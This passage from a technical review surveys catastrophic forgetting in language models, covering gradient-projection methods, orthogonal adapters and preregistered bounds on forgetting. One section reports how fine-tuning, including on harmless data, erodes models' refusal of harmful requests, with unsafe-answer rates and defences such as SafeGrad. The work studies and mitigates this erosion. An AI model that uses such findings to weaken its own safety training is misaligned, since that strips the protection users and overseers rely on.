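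Forgetting in OLMo-1B was nevertheless quite regular. Jin and Ren arranged the loss changes in a matrix with one row per new task and one column per excerpt. A rank-1 approximation, which models each loss change as the product of one number for the task and one for the excerpt, explained more than half of the variance. Under this approximation, the order in which excerpts are forgotten is essentially the same for every task. Three components explained about 69%. The patterns were more complicated in more recent models. Three components explained about 65% of the variance for OLMo 2, compared with more than 88% for the older Pythia and MPT models.

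These patterns make it possible to predict forgetting without comparing the content of the examples. Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 old examples after fine-tuning on a new task, then used results from earlier tasks to predict forgetting on the remaining old examples. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, this method identified forgotten answers with an F1 of 58.2%, compared with 6.4% for random guessing. An additive method, which sums one number for the task and one for the example, scored 55.8%, so most of the accuracy came from how much forgetting the task caused overall and how easily each example was forgotten. On unfamiliar tasks, the first method scored 42.9% and the additive method 43.6%.

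Favouring old examples with high predicted forgetting during replay protected other pretraining data significantly better than random replay in most settings. Choosing examples by gradient inner product was no better than choosing them at random. The forecasting method needs some training on the new task before it can measure forgetting on the 30 examples, so it cannot screen a dataset before training starts.

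### Function vectors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the model's internal activity to predict forgetting for whole tasks. A function vector summarises how a model represents a task. To compute one, the researchers show the model worked examples of the task and find the ten attention heads whose outputs matter most for doing it correctly. They average each of these heads' outputs over many prompts and add up the averages.

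Researchers trained four Llama and Mistral models with LoRA on sequences of five tasks and tested them on abilities such as common-sense reasoning. Performance usually fell as a test task's function vector moved away from its original direction. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the R² between vector similarity and performance reached 0.873 in one sequence. Performance was much less closely related to how far the weights had moved or to the similarity between final hidden states. For object counting, where the models didn't forget, function vectors had no clear relation to performance.

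The R² of 0.873 describes forgetting that has already happened, because it uses function vectors from the fine-tuned model. Jiang and colleagues also compared the test task's vector with the new task's vector before training on the new task, which could serve as a forecast. Lower similarity tended to go with more forgetting, but they show this in heatmaps and give no measure of accuracy. They also don't compare function vectors with gradient inner products. A function vector gives one value for a whole task, so it can't identify which individual answers are at risk.

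Their interventions suggest that the vectors are more than a by-product of forgetting. Adding a test task's original vector back into the fine-tuned model raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one sequence. In another test, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The first gain may be overstated, because they tried five layers and reported the best result. Still, the interventions restored performance without changing any weights, so at least some of the old ability was suppressed rather than erased.

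## Experiments that remove gradient conflict

Forgetting can correlate with gradient inner products even if gradient conflict doesn't cause it, as the case of weakly held answers showed. Changing the update to remove the conflict is a stronger test. If conflict causes forgetting, a model trained without it should keep its old abilities. For the test to be valid, the model must also learn the new task about as well as it does with ordinary training, because a model that barely trains will forget little anyway.

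### Projecting out the conflict

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, stores some examples from each earlier task. Before every update, it computes the gradient g_k on the stored examples of each earlier task k and requires

⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every k,

where g̃ is the gradient used for the update. If the new-task gradient already satisfies these conditions, GEM leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest vector that does. Finding this vector is cheap, because the problem has only one unknown per earlier task. Most of the extra cost comes from recomputing the old gradients. With a single earlier task, the solution is

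g̃ = g_new − (⟨g_old, g_new⟩ / ‖g_old‖²)·g_old.

In the earlier toy model, g_old = (1, 2) and g_new = (2, −2), so their inner product is −2 and ‖g_old‖² is 5. The projection adds 0.4·(1, 2) to the new gradient to give (2.4, −1.2), which is orthogonal to g_old. A step along the projected gradient therefore leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. At a learning rate of 0.01, it lowers the new loss by about 0.072, compared with 0.08 for the original step.

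GEM almost eliminated forgetting on 20 tasks made from rotated handwritten digits. After five passes through each task's data, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 43% and lost 40 points on earlier tasks, while GEM reached 89% and lost two points. A network trained on all the tasks shuffled together also reached 89%.

However, GEM sometimes does more than remove conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that it helped to add a small extra amount of the old gradients to the projected update, which trains the model somewhat on the stored examples. GEM's results also depend on how well those examples represent the old tasks. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, final accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

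Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the network's outputs instead of its loss. On a well-learned example, an output's gradient can still be large when the loss gradient is nearly zero. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores output gradients from earlier tasks, converts them into perpendicular vectors v_i that span the same space, and removes all of that space from the new gradient:

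g̃ = g_new − Σ (⟨g_new, v_i⟩ / ‖v_i‖²)·v_i.

Unlike GEM, OGD removes helpful components of the new gradient along with harmful ones. It also computes each task's stored gradients only once, at the end of that task. To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task and computed them only for the correct label's output.

A small network trained in turn on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, ended with 60.6% accuracy on the first version under ordinary training and 79.5% under orthogonal gradient descent (OGD). Both methods reached 92.4% on the last version, so OGD did not protect the old tasks by learning less of the newest one. Larger learning rates made OGD worse, as one would expect if the stored gradients are accurate only near the weights where they were computed. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning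 with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove that OGD resists forgetting when the neural tangent kernel stays constant, and stress that changes in the kernel matter in practice.

### What else projection changes

Projecting against the old loss gradient removes only the first-order term of the change in old loss. In the earlier example with L_old = ½(x² + 25y²), the inner product is positive, so GEM would not change the step, and the old loss would still rise by 0.116. Making the step orthogonal to the old gradient leaves only movement along y. The old loss then rises slightly more, by 0.125, because the removed component was lowering it.

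Protecting outputs would prevent this damage, but it can also block learning. Suppose the old loss comes from two outputs, x and 5y, which should both be zero. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 5), span the whole plane, so OGD would block every update. A large network has many more parameters than stored gradients, so OGD still leaves directions in which it can learn.

Projection also shortens the update to √(1 − c²) of the new gradient's length, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. The update is 1.3% shorter at a cosine of −0.16 and 56% shorter at −0.9. Freezing conflicting parameters, as in the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, removes roughly half of the update's entries, which shortens it by about 30% if those entries are typical in size.

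Small reductions can add up over a run. Suppose each of 1,000 updates has length 1 and a cosine of −0.16 with a fixed old gradient, while the rest of each update points in a random direction. The conflicting parts add up to a distance of 160, while the random parts largely cancel and total about 31. Projecting the conflicting part out of every update would therefore shorten the total weight change by about 81%. A shorter weight change usually means less forgetting, whatever its direction.

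A good experiment therefore needs a control that matches the size of the weight change. Experimenters can rescale the projected updates so that the model moves as far as in ordinary training, or they can remove the same number of random directions. If forgetting falls only when the removed directions come from the old task, the direction of the update matters, not just its size. Most of the studies below lack such a control, although the tests of backGP described earlier did find less forgetting without smaller updates.

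### Orthogonal adapters

With LoRA, developers can give each task its own adapter and keep the new adapter away from the old ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, call their version O-LoRA. It freezes the earlier adapters, trains a new one and adds all of them to the original weights. In the notation that *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) uses for the method, the training loss for task t includes a penalty proportional to

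Σ ‖B_iᵀB_t‖_F²,

summed over the earlier tasks i. If the penalty is zero, the new adapter changes each layer's output only in directions perpendicular to those that the old adapters use.

O-LoRA needs no old data because it assumes that the old adapters span the old tasks' important gradient directions. This assumption can fail. Suppose a layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂, and the old task needs u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. If both start at zero, the old adapter changes only u₁. A new adapter that changes only u₂ is orthogonal to the old one but still damages the old task.

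On a sequence of text-classification tasks with T5-large, average final accuracy was 43.7% with one adapter trained on every task in turn, 66.4% with a new adapter for each task, and 75.8% with new adapters and the orthogonality penalty. The penalty's own effect is the difference between the last two figures, 9.4 points, which is less than half of the 22.7 points gained from using separate adapters. On a sequence of 15 tasks, the penalty added 8.4 points.

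O-LoRA can reduce its penalty by shrinking B_t as well as by rotating it, so these gains may partly reflect smaller updates. Results for general knowledge also suggest this. After LLaMA-7B learned the classification tasks, its MMLU score fell from 37.5% to 28.6% with separate adapters and to 33.6% with O-LoRA. The penalty protects only earlier adapters, and most of the knowledge that MMLU tests comes from pretraining.

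The benefit also seems to depend on the tasks, since Steele found almost no difference between O-LoRA and ordinary LoRA. Orthogonality is not the only way to get it. *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that N-LoRA, which makes adapters sparse instead of orthogonal, averaged 78.8% on the shorter sequence, while the paper's own method, GORP, averaged 79.8%. GORP projects gradients away from earlier tasks' directions, but it also trains additional full-rank parameters, so its higher score cannot be attributed to projection alone.

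*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) provides a more informative comparison. The method sets A before training, freezes it and trains only B (the paper swaps the two letters). It collects the new task's inputs to each layer, removes from them the main directions of the old tasks' inputs, and uses the strongest remaining directions as the rows of A.

If the rows of A are exactly orthogonal to an old input x_old, then Ax_old = 0, so the adapter's output BAx_old is also zero, however large B becomes. InfLoRA therefore prevents both first-order and second-order damage on that input. In practice, it protects only the main directions of the old inputs, so some interference remains.

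Liang and Li compared four ways of choosing A for a vision transformer that learned 200 image classes in 5, 10 or 20 separate tasks. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Directions in A | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| Strongest new-task directions | 67.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, with old directions removed | 75.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Strongest new-task directions, with old directions removed | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |

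With 20 tasks, removing the old directions from the new-task inputs raised accuracy by 30 points, and the improvement came from higher accuracy on the old tasks. When the model used random directions or the strongest new-task directions, it did better on the newest task but much worse on earlier ones than with protected random directions.

Differences in adapter size probably don't explain this result, although Liang and Li do not report the adapters' norms. In the last three rows of the table, A has orthonormal rows, so the adapter BA has the same Frobenius norm as B. Adam also makes similarly sized updates to B regardless of the gradient's size. The experiment therefore supports the view that direction matters, but it can't separate the effects of gradient conflict and curvature because InfLoRA reduces both.

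### Surgery on adapter gradients

*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* proposes Ortho-LoRA, which checks the B and A terms of the adapter inner product separately and projects a matrix's gradient only if its term is negative. For example, if the B term is −3 and the A term is +1, the total is −2. Projecting the whole gradient would make the total zero, while projecting only B's part removes the −3 and leaves a total of +1.

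Ortho-LoRA trains several tasks together, so it tests interference between current tasks rather than forgetting. With RoBERTa-base on three language tasks, the average score was 89.9 with a separate adapter for each task, 88.4 with one shared adapter, and 89.6 with a shared adapter and gradient projection. Projection recovered 80% of the loss from sharing, though the abstract reports 95%. The gain from projection shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32, which fits the paper's argument that conflict does more harm at low rank. But the paper has no matched-size control, and the method passes the projected gradients through AdamW, which can reintroduce some of the conflict.

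SLICE, a lighter intervention from Pasquali and colleagues, changes only the adapter's starting point. Before each new task, it estimates the full-matrix gradients on the new and old tasks from a few batches. If they conflict, it subtracts some or all of the conflicting component from the new gradient. It then builds the starting B and A from the singular vectors of the resulting gradient and adjusts the frozen weights so that the model's initial outputs stay the same. Training after that is unrestricted, so new conflict can still appear.

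Pasquali and colleagues tested SLICE with rank-64 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used three existing task sequences and built three more by searching over a million combinations for tasks with strongly opposed gradients. The best control is LoRA-GA, which initialises the adapter from the new-task gradient in the same way but without gradient surgery. The table shows forgetting in points, where negative values mean improvement on earlier tasks. SLICE here subtracts the whole conflicting component.

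| Task sequence | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA-GA | SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| G2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| TRACE | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Opposed 1 | 14.7 | 5.1 | −4.0 |
| Opposed 2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Opposed 3 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

Average forgetting was 7.9 points with ordinary LoRA, 4.2 with LoRA-GA and 3.4 with SLICE, so most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA came from the gradient-based initialisation rather than the surgery. Compared with LoRA-GA, SLICE reduced forgetting on two of the six sequences and increased it on four. Including the runs with weaker surgery, it reduced forgetting in 9 of 18 comparisons.

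These scores are also noisy, because Pasquali and colleagues used at most 64 test examples per task. For a task scored as right or wrong, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to six points. On the third opposed sequence, doubling the adapter's scaling constant α had a larger effect than surgery, raising forgetting under half-strength surgery from −0.9 to 12.8 points.

Ordinary LoRA forgot a lot on the first and third opposed sequences but only 1.4 points on the second, although the search had selected all three for strong conflict. Conflict between gradients on the original model therefore does not guarantee forgetting.

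### Refusal when the training data include harmful answers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning data that mixed an ordinary task, such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews, with some harmful examples. They compared the gradient on this data with the gradient on a separate set of refusal examples. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when the data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were. In a run where a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine stayed negative throughout training.

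SafeGrad computes the fine-tuning gradient and the refusal gradient at every step. If they conflict, it projects the fine-tuning gradient to be orthogonal to the refusal gradient. It then adds the refusal gradient to the result. When 5% to 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful test requests after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the sentiment task was nearly the same, at 94.3% and 93.7%. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

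These results don't show how much the projection contributed, because SafeGrad also trains the model on refusals. Its refusal loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current model's, which provides much more information than a single target answer. When two versions both used projection and only ten refusal examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe with this loss and 31.5% with the usual loss.

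The closest comparison without projection is SafeInstr, which mixes refusal examples into the fine-tuning data. When 20% of the data were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 32.7% of harmful requests with SafeInstr, 11.7% with projection and the usual refusal loss, and 4.4% with the full SafeGrad method. But SafeGrad also gave refusals more weight, because it used a separate refusal batch at every step, while SafeInstr mixed 100 refusal examples with 1,000 others. A cleaner test would remove only the projection from SafeGrad.

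The projection probably does matter, though, because of the gradients' relative lengths. Suppose the refusal gradient has length 1 and the cosine is −0.16. If the fine-tuning gradient also has length 1, their sum has a component of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 along the refusal gradient, so a small step still improves refusal. If the fine-tuning gradient is ten times longer, the component is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the step weakens refusal. With projection, the component is 1 in both cases.

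The second case is likely early in training. The divergence loss and its gradient are exactly zero at first because the model hasn't yet changed. Once it has changed a little, the refusal gradient is small but its direction is informative, and the projection depends only on that direction. SafeGrad recomputes this gradient at every step, so it can respond to conflict that a measurement before training would miss.

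### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when the data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing harmless examples with little gradient conflict prevents this. They used two published rankings of how strongly each example's gradient conflicts with safety. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two versions of it with extra refusal training, on small sets of either low-conflict or random examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered unsafely.

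| Model | Before | Random data | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict data did less damage than random data in five of the six comparisons, but refusal still degraded badly in all of them. With low-conflict data, the rise in unsafe answers was 65% to 111% of the rise with random data. In the exception, the difference is only a little larger than the ordinary variation between runs, since another set of random-data results in the same paper differs from these by up to four points.

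Guo and colleagues state that high-conflict examples also weakened refusal, but they give no figures. Springer and colleagues found that instructions selected by gradient matching did more damage than random ones under full fine-tuning. Together, the studies suggest that damage increases with conflict but remains substantial when conflict is low.

Guo and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They computed the Fisher matrix for refusals, which averages the products of each refusal's gradient with itself, and used its largest eigenvalue to measure sharpness. Extra refusal training reduced this eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests,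 but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway in the last layers that turns this recognition into a refusal.

The rise in sharpness could be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. For a single target token with probability p, the output gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, and the Fisher matrix contains the square of that gradient. A fall in p from 0.99 to about 0.967 would therefore produce an 11-fold rise. But a general loss of confidence doesn't easily explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so where the change occurred may still be informative.

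In another experiment, copying the last layer's internal activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the first word of the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the model computes its first word almost directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

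The evidence is stronger that fine-tuning suppresses refusal without erasing it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten refusal examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. In the model with the most refusal training, starting each answer with a fixed apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights.

LoRA protected refusal well with little fine-tuning data, but less well with more. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples.

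| Model | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, original | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

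Guo and colleagues attribute LoRA's protection to smaller movement in the directions that matter for refusal. This movement builds up as training continues. With 100 examples, the adapter started from B = 0 and received only about 20 updates, so it may not have moved far. They report neither the size of the weight changes nor how well each model learned the new data.

Full fine-tuning also harmed general knowledge. After training on 100 examples, the original Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, but only to 68.2% with LoRA. The full updates therefore disrupted the model generally, even if they damaged refusal most. ASAM, an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss, also reduced the harm to refusal, but usually by less than LoRA did.

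### Conflict at the start and during the run

The SafeGrad experiments and those of Guo and colleagues tested different interventions, which may explain why their results seem to disagree about whether gradient conflict weakens refusal. Guo and colleagues chose data with relatively little conflict and then trained without restrictions, so conflict could still have increased during the run. SafeGrad removed conflict as it arose, using a refusal gradient recomputed at every step.

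Selecting low-ranked examples doesn't guarantee a positive inner product at the start, because those examples only conflict less than others in the same dataset. A model that refuses almost every harmful request also starts with a refusal gradient close to zero, so most of the later damage must come from curvature or from gradients that change as the weights move.

Refusal can therefore degrade without strong conflict in the training data, though such conflict makes the damage worse. But in the limit of very small steps, the loss on refusals can rise only if the two gradients conflict at some point during training. With ordinary steps, curvature within a step can also raise the loss, and Adam can turn a harmless gradient into a harmful update.

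An experiment could separate these causes by fine-tuning on harmless data and projecting each finished Adam update against the current refusal gradient. It would include no refusal training, and it would rescale the updates so that the total weight change matched an ordinary run's. If refusal survived, conflict that develops during training would be the main cause of the damage. If refusal still collapsed, curvature within steps would be the likelier explanation, as long as the refusal gradient was computed from enough examples to represent the behaviour.

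## Preregistered tests of bounds computed before a run

A developer may want to know which facts a model will retain after a planned fine-tuning run, without changing the run. Su and Zhang leave the updates unchanged and compute, before the run, an upper bound on the probability that the model will forget each protected fact. They fixed many of their predictions and pass criteria in advance, so their work also tests how accurate gradient-based forecasts are on new data.

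### Repeating the same run

Su and Zhang trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on all linear layers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, the model first learned the 320 invented associations described at the start, each in two phrasings, with a third kept for testing. It then trained on the 128 new associations using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in batches of eight, with each batch gradient clipped to a length of at most 1. Other experiments used CounterFact, a dataset for editing facts in language models. In these, the 64 protected facts were true statements the model had already learned in pretraining, and the new data were 256 altered facts about other subjects.

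Each forecast starts with a reference run through the new data in one fixed order. A fact is eligible if its margin stays positive at every check in this run. Su and Zhang then returned to the same starting weights and usually trained 32 more times, with the batches in a different order each time. These test runs show how often the model forgets each eligible fact. They want to bound the probability of forgetting a fact, which is the share of batch orders that would make the model forget it.

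A condition is one combination of model, dataset, learning rate and random seed. Eight conditions ran for 80 steps instead of the usual 40.

### Response coefficients

The inner product of a margin's gradient with a small weight perturbation predicts the immediate change in the margin. Predicting the margin many steps later also requires knowing how the training in between alters the perturbation.

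*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives how a small change in the weights carries through later SGD steps. If the weights shift by a small δ before a step, the shift after the step is (I − ηH)δ, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the new loss on that step's batch. Every later step multiplies the shift by another such matrix. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, leaving about 11% of it after ten steps. If the curvature is −2, the factor is 1.2 and the shift grows about sixfold over the same ten steps.

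The margin at step t changes by the inner product of its gradient with the shift as it stands at that step. Applying the same matrices to the gradient in reverse order gives a vector q_{t,s}, whose inner product with the original shift at step s predicts the same change. Su and Zhang call the entries of this vector response coefficients. When t = s, they are the entries of the margin's gradient.

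Su and Zhang measure the coefficients by a procedure called probing instead of computing Hessians. They use the margin gradients of 16 protected facts to choose eight directions in the adapter's parameters. Every ten steps of the reference run, they move the weights by 0.02 forwards and backwards along each direction. After each move, they replay the remaining batches in the same order and record the margins. The coefficient for a direction is the difference between its two margins divided by 0.04.

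In a test run, each update contains noise because the batch differs from the average batch. Let ξ_s be the noise in the clipped gradient at step s, restricted to the eight directions. The first-order model predicts that a fact's margin at step t will be

Ŷ_t = m_t + Σ_{s<t} η⟨q_{t,s}, ξ_s⟩,

where m_t is the margin in the reference run. Su and Zhang call this prediction the linear surrogate. It assumes that test runs scatter around the reference run, although the reference run is itself just one of the possible batch orders.

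### Good local predictions and five failed forecasts

The correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 mentioned earlier come from 15 runs on six models, in which Su and Zhang nudged the weights along random combinations of the eight directions.

Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) provide independent evidence that first-order predictions can remain accurate through a whole run. They differentiated a model's final loss with respect to each training example's weight, then predicted the effect of deleting random examples. For Gemma-2B with LoRA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 when they deleted 1% of the data. Accuracy fell as they deleted more, up to 20%.

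Su and Zhang's correlations are weaker evidence about forgetting than they appear. The test nudges used the same eight directions as the probes, while real update noise also has components in other directions. All 15 runs also used a learning rate of 0.002, at which the models forgot almost nothing. In four earlier conditions at that rate, Su and Zhang recorded only five cases of forgetting across all eligible facts and test runs. Three further runs at higher rates, from 0.008 to 0.012, gave correlations of 0.939 to 0.995.

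Five forecasts based on the response model then missed their preregistered criteria:

- **Probability of forgetting.** With Gaussian noise added to the model, the average error in each fact's forecast probability was 0.060, above the limit of 0.05. Every error was a false alarm.
- **Direction of noise.** Rotating artificial noise without changing its size should have changed the forgetting rate by 0.145. The measured difference was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.105.
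- **Drifting coefficients.** Facts whose coefficients drifted more should have had larger prediction errors. The rank correlation fell from 0.639 on the original facts to 0.075 on 128 fresh ones.
- **Matching margins.** Models with the same margins should have had the same range of futures, whatever their training history. The test rejected this (p = 0.00035).
- **Diverging runs.** Two directions taken from the protected facts' gradients should have predicted how runs diverge. They predicted how far the runs diverged, with a rank correlation of 0.658, but not in which direction.

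The probability forecast missed narrowly, and the forecast of diverging runs was partly right. The failure of the drift statistic matters most for the bounds below, because they also depend on how much the coefficients change.

One reason for the failures is that the runs moved the weights beyond the range in which the response model had been checked. In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang checked the model only up to a weight change of 0.080, where its relative error was already 0.37. The median margin was 0.71 and the median response to a unit weight change was 0.50, so forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 0.71/0.50 ≈ 1.4. This is about 18 times the largest change checked, the factor given earlier. The estimate is rough because it extends the linear model far beyond the checked range. But update noise alone moves the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run leaves that range whether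 or not the model forgets anything.

### What local measurements can determine

Su and Zhang prove two theorems about forecasting a whole run from measurements in a limited region. Let P(A) be the true probability of some event during training, such as forgetting a fact, and Q(A) the probability according to a local model. At each step inside the region, let ε_t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of outcomes for the next step. If τ is the time at which training first leaves the region, then

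|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ P(τ ≤ T) + Σ ε_t.

The proof uses a coupling, which runs the real process and the model side by side with shared randomness so that they take the same step as often as possible. They separate at step t with probability at most ε_t. If they never separate and never leave the region, they agree about the event. For example, if ε_t is 0.001 at each of 40 steps and training leaves the region with probability 0.02, the forecast is off by at most 40 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.06. If training is certain to leave the region, as appears to be the case in Qwen3-0.6B, the bound on the error is at least 1 and rules out nothing.

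The non-identifiability theorem shows that more precise local measurements would not solve this. For any region, some pairs of smooth systems behave identically inside it, including their noise and derivatives up to any chosen order, but differ in the probability of some later event by p, which can be as large as 1. A forecast based only on the region must be the same for both systems, so it is wrong by at least p/2 for one of them.

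Suppose a fact's margin is 0.7 − 0.5w while the weight change w is below 0.08. Beyond that point, the margin could keep falling at the same rate and reach zero at w = 1.4, or it could level off near 0.6 and never reach zero. Measurements below 0.08 would be the same in both cases.

The theorem allows any smooth behaviour outside the region, including behaviour that real networks may never show. A known limit on curvature, like the smoothness constant L used earlier, would exclude many extreme cases. Without such a limit, local measurements cannot guarantee that a model will remember a fact, though a forecast based on them may still work in practice.

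### Deriving the bounds

Su and Zhang therefore prove a guarantee for the linear surrogate and test whether it also holds for the model. They set a boundary at a margin of 0.01. Let a be the distance from the fact's lowest reference margin to this boundary. The surrogate crosses the boundary only if noise lowers the margin by more than a at some check.

The natural tool is a martingale, which is a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The surrogate's noise term is not quite a martingale, because q_{t,s} depends on t and each new check therefore reweights the old noise. Su and Zhang split the noise term into two sums:

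S_t = Σ_{s<t} η⟨q_{T,s}, ξ_s⟩

D_t = Σ_{s<t} η⟨q_{t,s} − q_{T,s}, ξ_s⟩

S_t uses the coefficients for the final step T throughout, so it is a martingale. D_t corrects for using the final coefficients at earlier checks.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term of D_t is at most η‖q_{t,s} − q_{T,s}‖‖ξ_s‖ in size. Clipping limits both the batch gradient and its average to a length of G₀ = 1, so the noise ξ_s, which is the difference between them, has length at most 2G₀. Therefore |D_t| ≤ R, where

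R = 2ηG₀ · max_t Σ_{s<t} ‖q_{t,s} − q_{T,s}‖.

R measures how much the response coefficients change during the run, in units of margin. The probes measure the coefficients only every ten steps, so each measured difference represents a whole ten-step interval.

If the surrogate crosses the boundary, S_t + D_t is below −a, so S_t must have fallen by more than a − R. Cauchy–Schwarz also limits each step of S_t to c = 2ηG₀ · max_s ‖q_{T,s}‖. We still need to bound the probability that a martingale with steps of at most c ever falls by a − R.

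Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, set out an argument that covers many such bounds. Let M_t = −S_t and choose a positive number λ. The quantity exp(λM_t − λ²c²t/2) starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity reaches a level K at any time with probability at most 1/K. If M_t reaches a − R within T steps, the quantity reaches at least exp(λ(a − R) − λ²c²T/2). The best choice is λ = (a − R)/(Tc²), which gives the Azuma bound:

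P(crossing) ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2Tc²)).

This bound allows every step to be as large as clipping permits. Freedman's inequality uses the variance of the steps as well. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, proves it with a similar exponential quantity, in which the accumulated variance replaces most of the worst-case term:

P(crossing) ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))).

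V must be at least the sum of the step variances, each calculated given the past. Su and Zhang estimate this sum from the response coefficients and the measured noise, then double the estimate as a safety factor. Both bounds hold simultaneously for every check in the run, so they need no further correction for repeated checks.

Control engineers also use Freedman's inequality. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) use it to bound the probability that a simulated walking robot leaves its safe region within a given number of steps. Methods that always assume the worst disturbance make such a robot overly cautious, because the worst disturbance is rare.

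Suppose a = 1, R = 0.2, V = 0.05, c = 0.1 and T = 40. The noise must then lower S_t by 0.8. The Freedman bound is exp(−0.64/0.153) ≈ 0.015, while the Azuma bound is exp(−0.64/0.8) ≈ 0.45. The Azuma bound is much larger because it uses Tc² = 0.4 where Freedman uses V + c(a − R)/3 ≈ 0.077. Increasing R to 0.5 raises the Freedman bound to about 0.15. If R is at least a, neither bound gives any guarantee.

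A bound below 0.05 certifies only the fact it was computed for. If 20 facts each have a bound of 0.04, the probability of losing at least one of them is guaranteed only to be at most 0.8.

Su and Zhang tested a complete Freedman bound, which includes R, and a simplified one, which sets R to zero. The simplified bound is 0.0025 in the example. They also tested an Azuma bound with R set to zero, so its guarantee covers only a surrogate that uses the final coefficients throughout.

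### Results over 112 conditions

A bound fails on a fact if the model forgets the fact in significantly more test runs than the bound allows, after correcting for testing 64 facts. A condition fails if the bound fails on any of its facts. The table pools all 112 conditions. A fact-run is one certified fact in one test run, and the last column gives the number of forgetting events that would be consistent with the bounds.

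| Rule | Eligible facts certified | Failed conditions | Fact-runs | Forgetting events | Events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Freedman | 81.0% | 14 | 118,928 | 344 | 468 |
| Per-time Freedman | 74.5% | 5 | 109,264 | 188 | 513 |
| Complete Freedman | 23.8% | 0 | 34,256 | 0 | 131 |
| Azuma | 17.3% | 0 | 24,688 | 0 | 179 |
| Every fact with R < a | 31.0% | 0 | 44,976 | 0 | 2,249 |

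The models forgot facts certified by the simplified bound less often than it allowed, so the bound looks safe on average. But it failed badly on 34 individual facts, all of which had R ≥ a. The complete bound cannot certify facts with R ≥ a, and the models never forgot a fact that it did certify.

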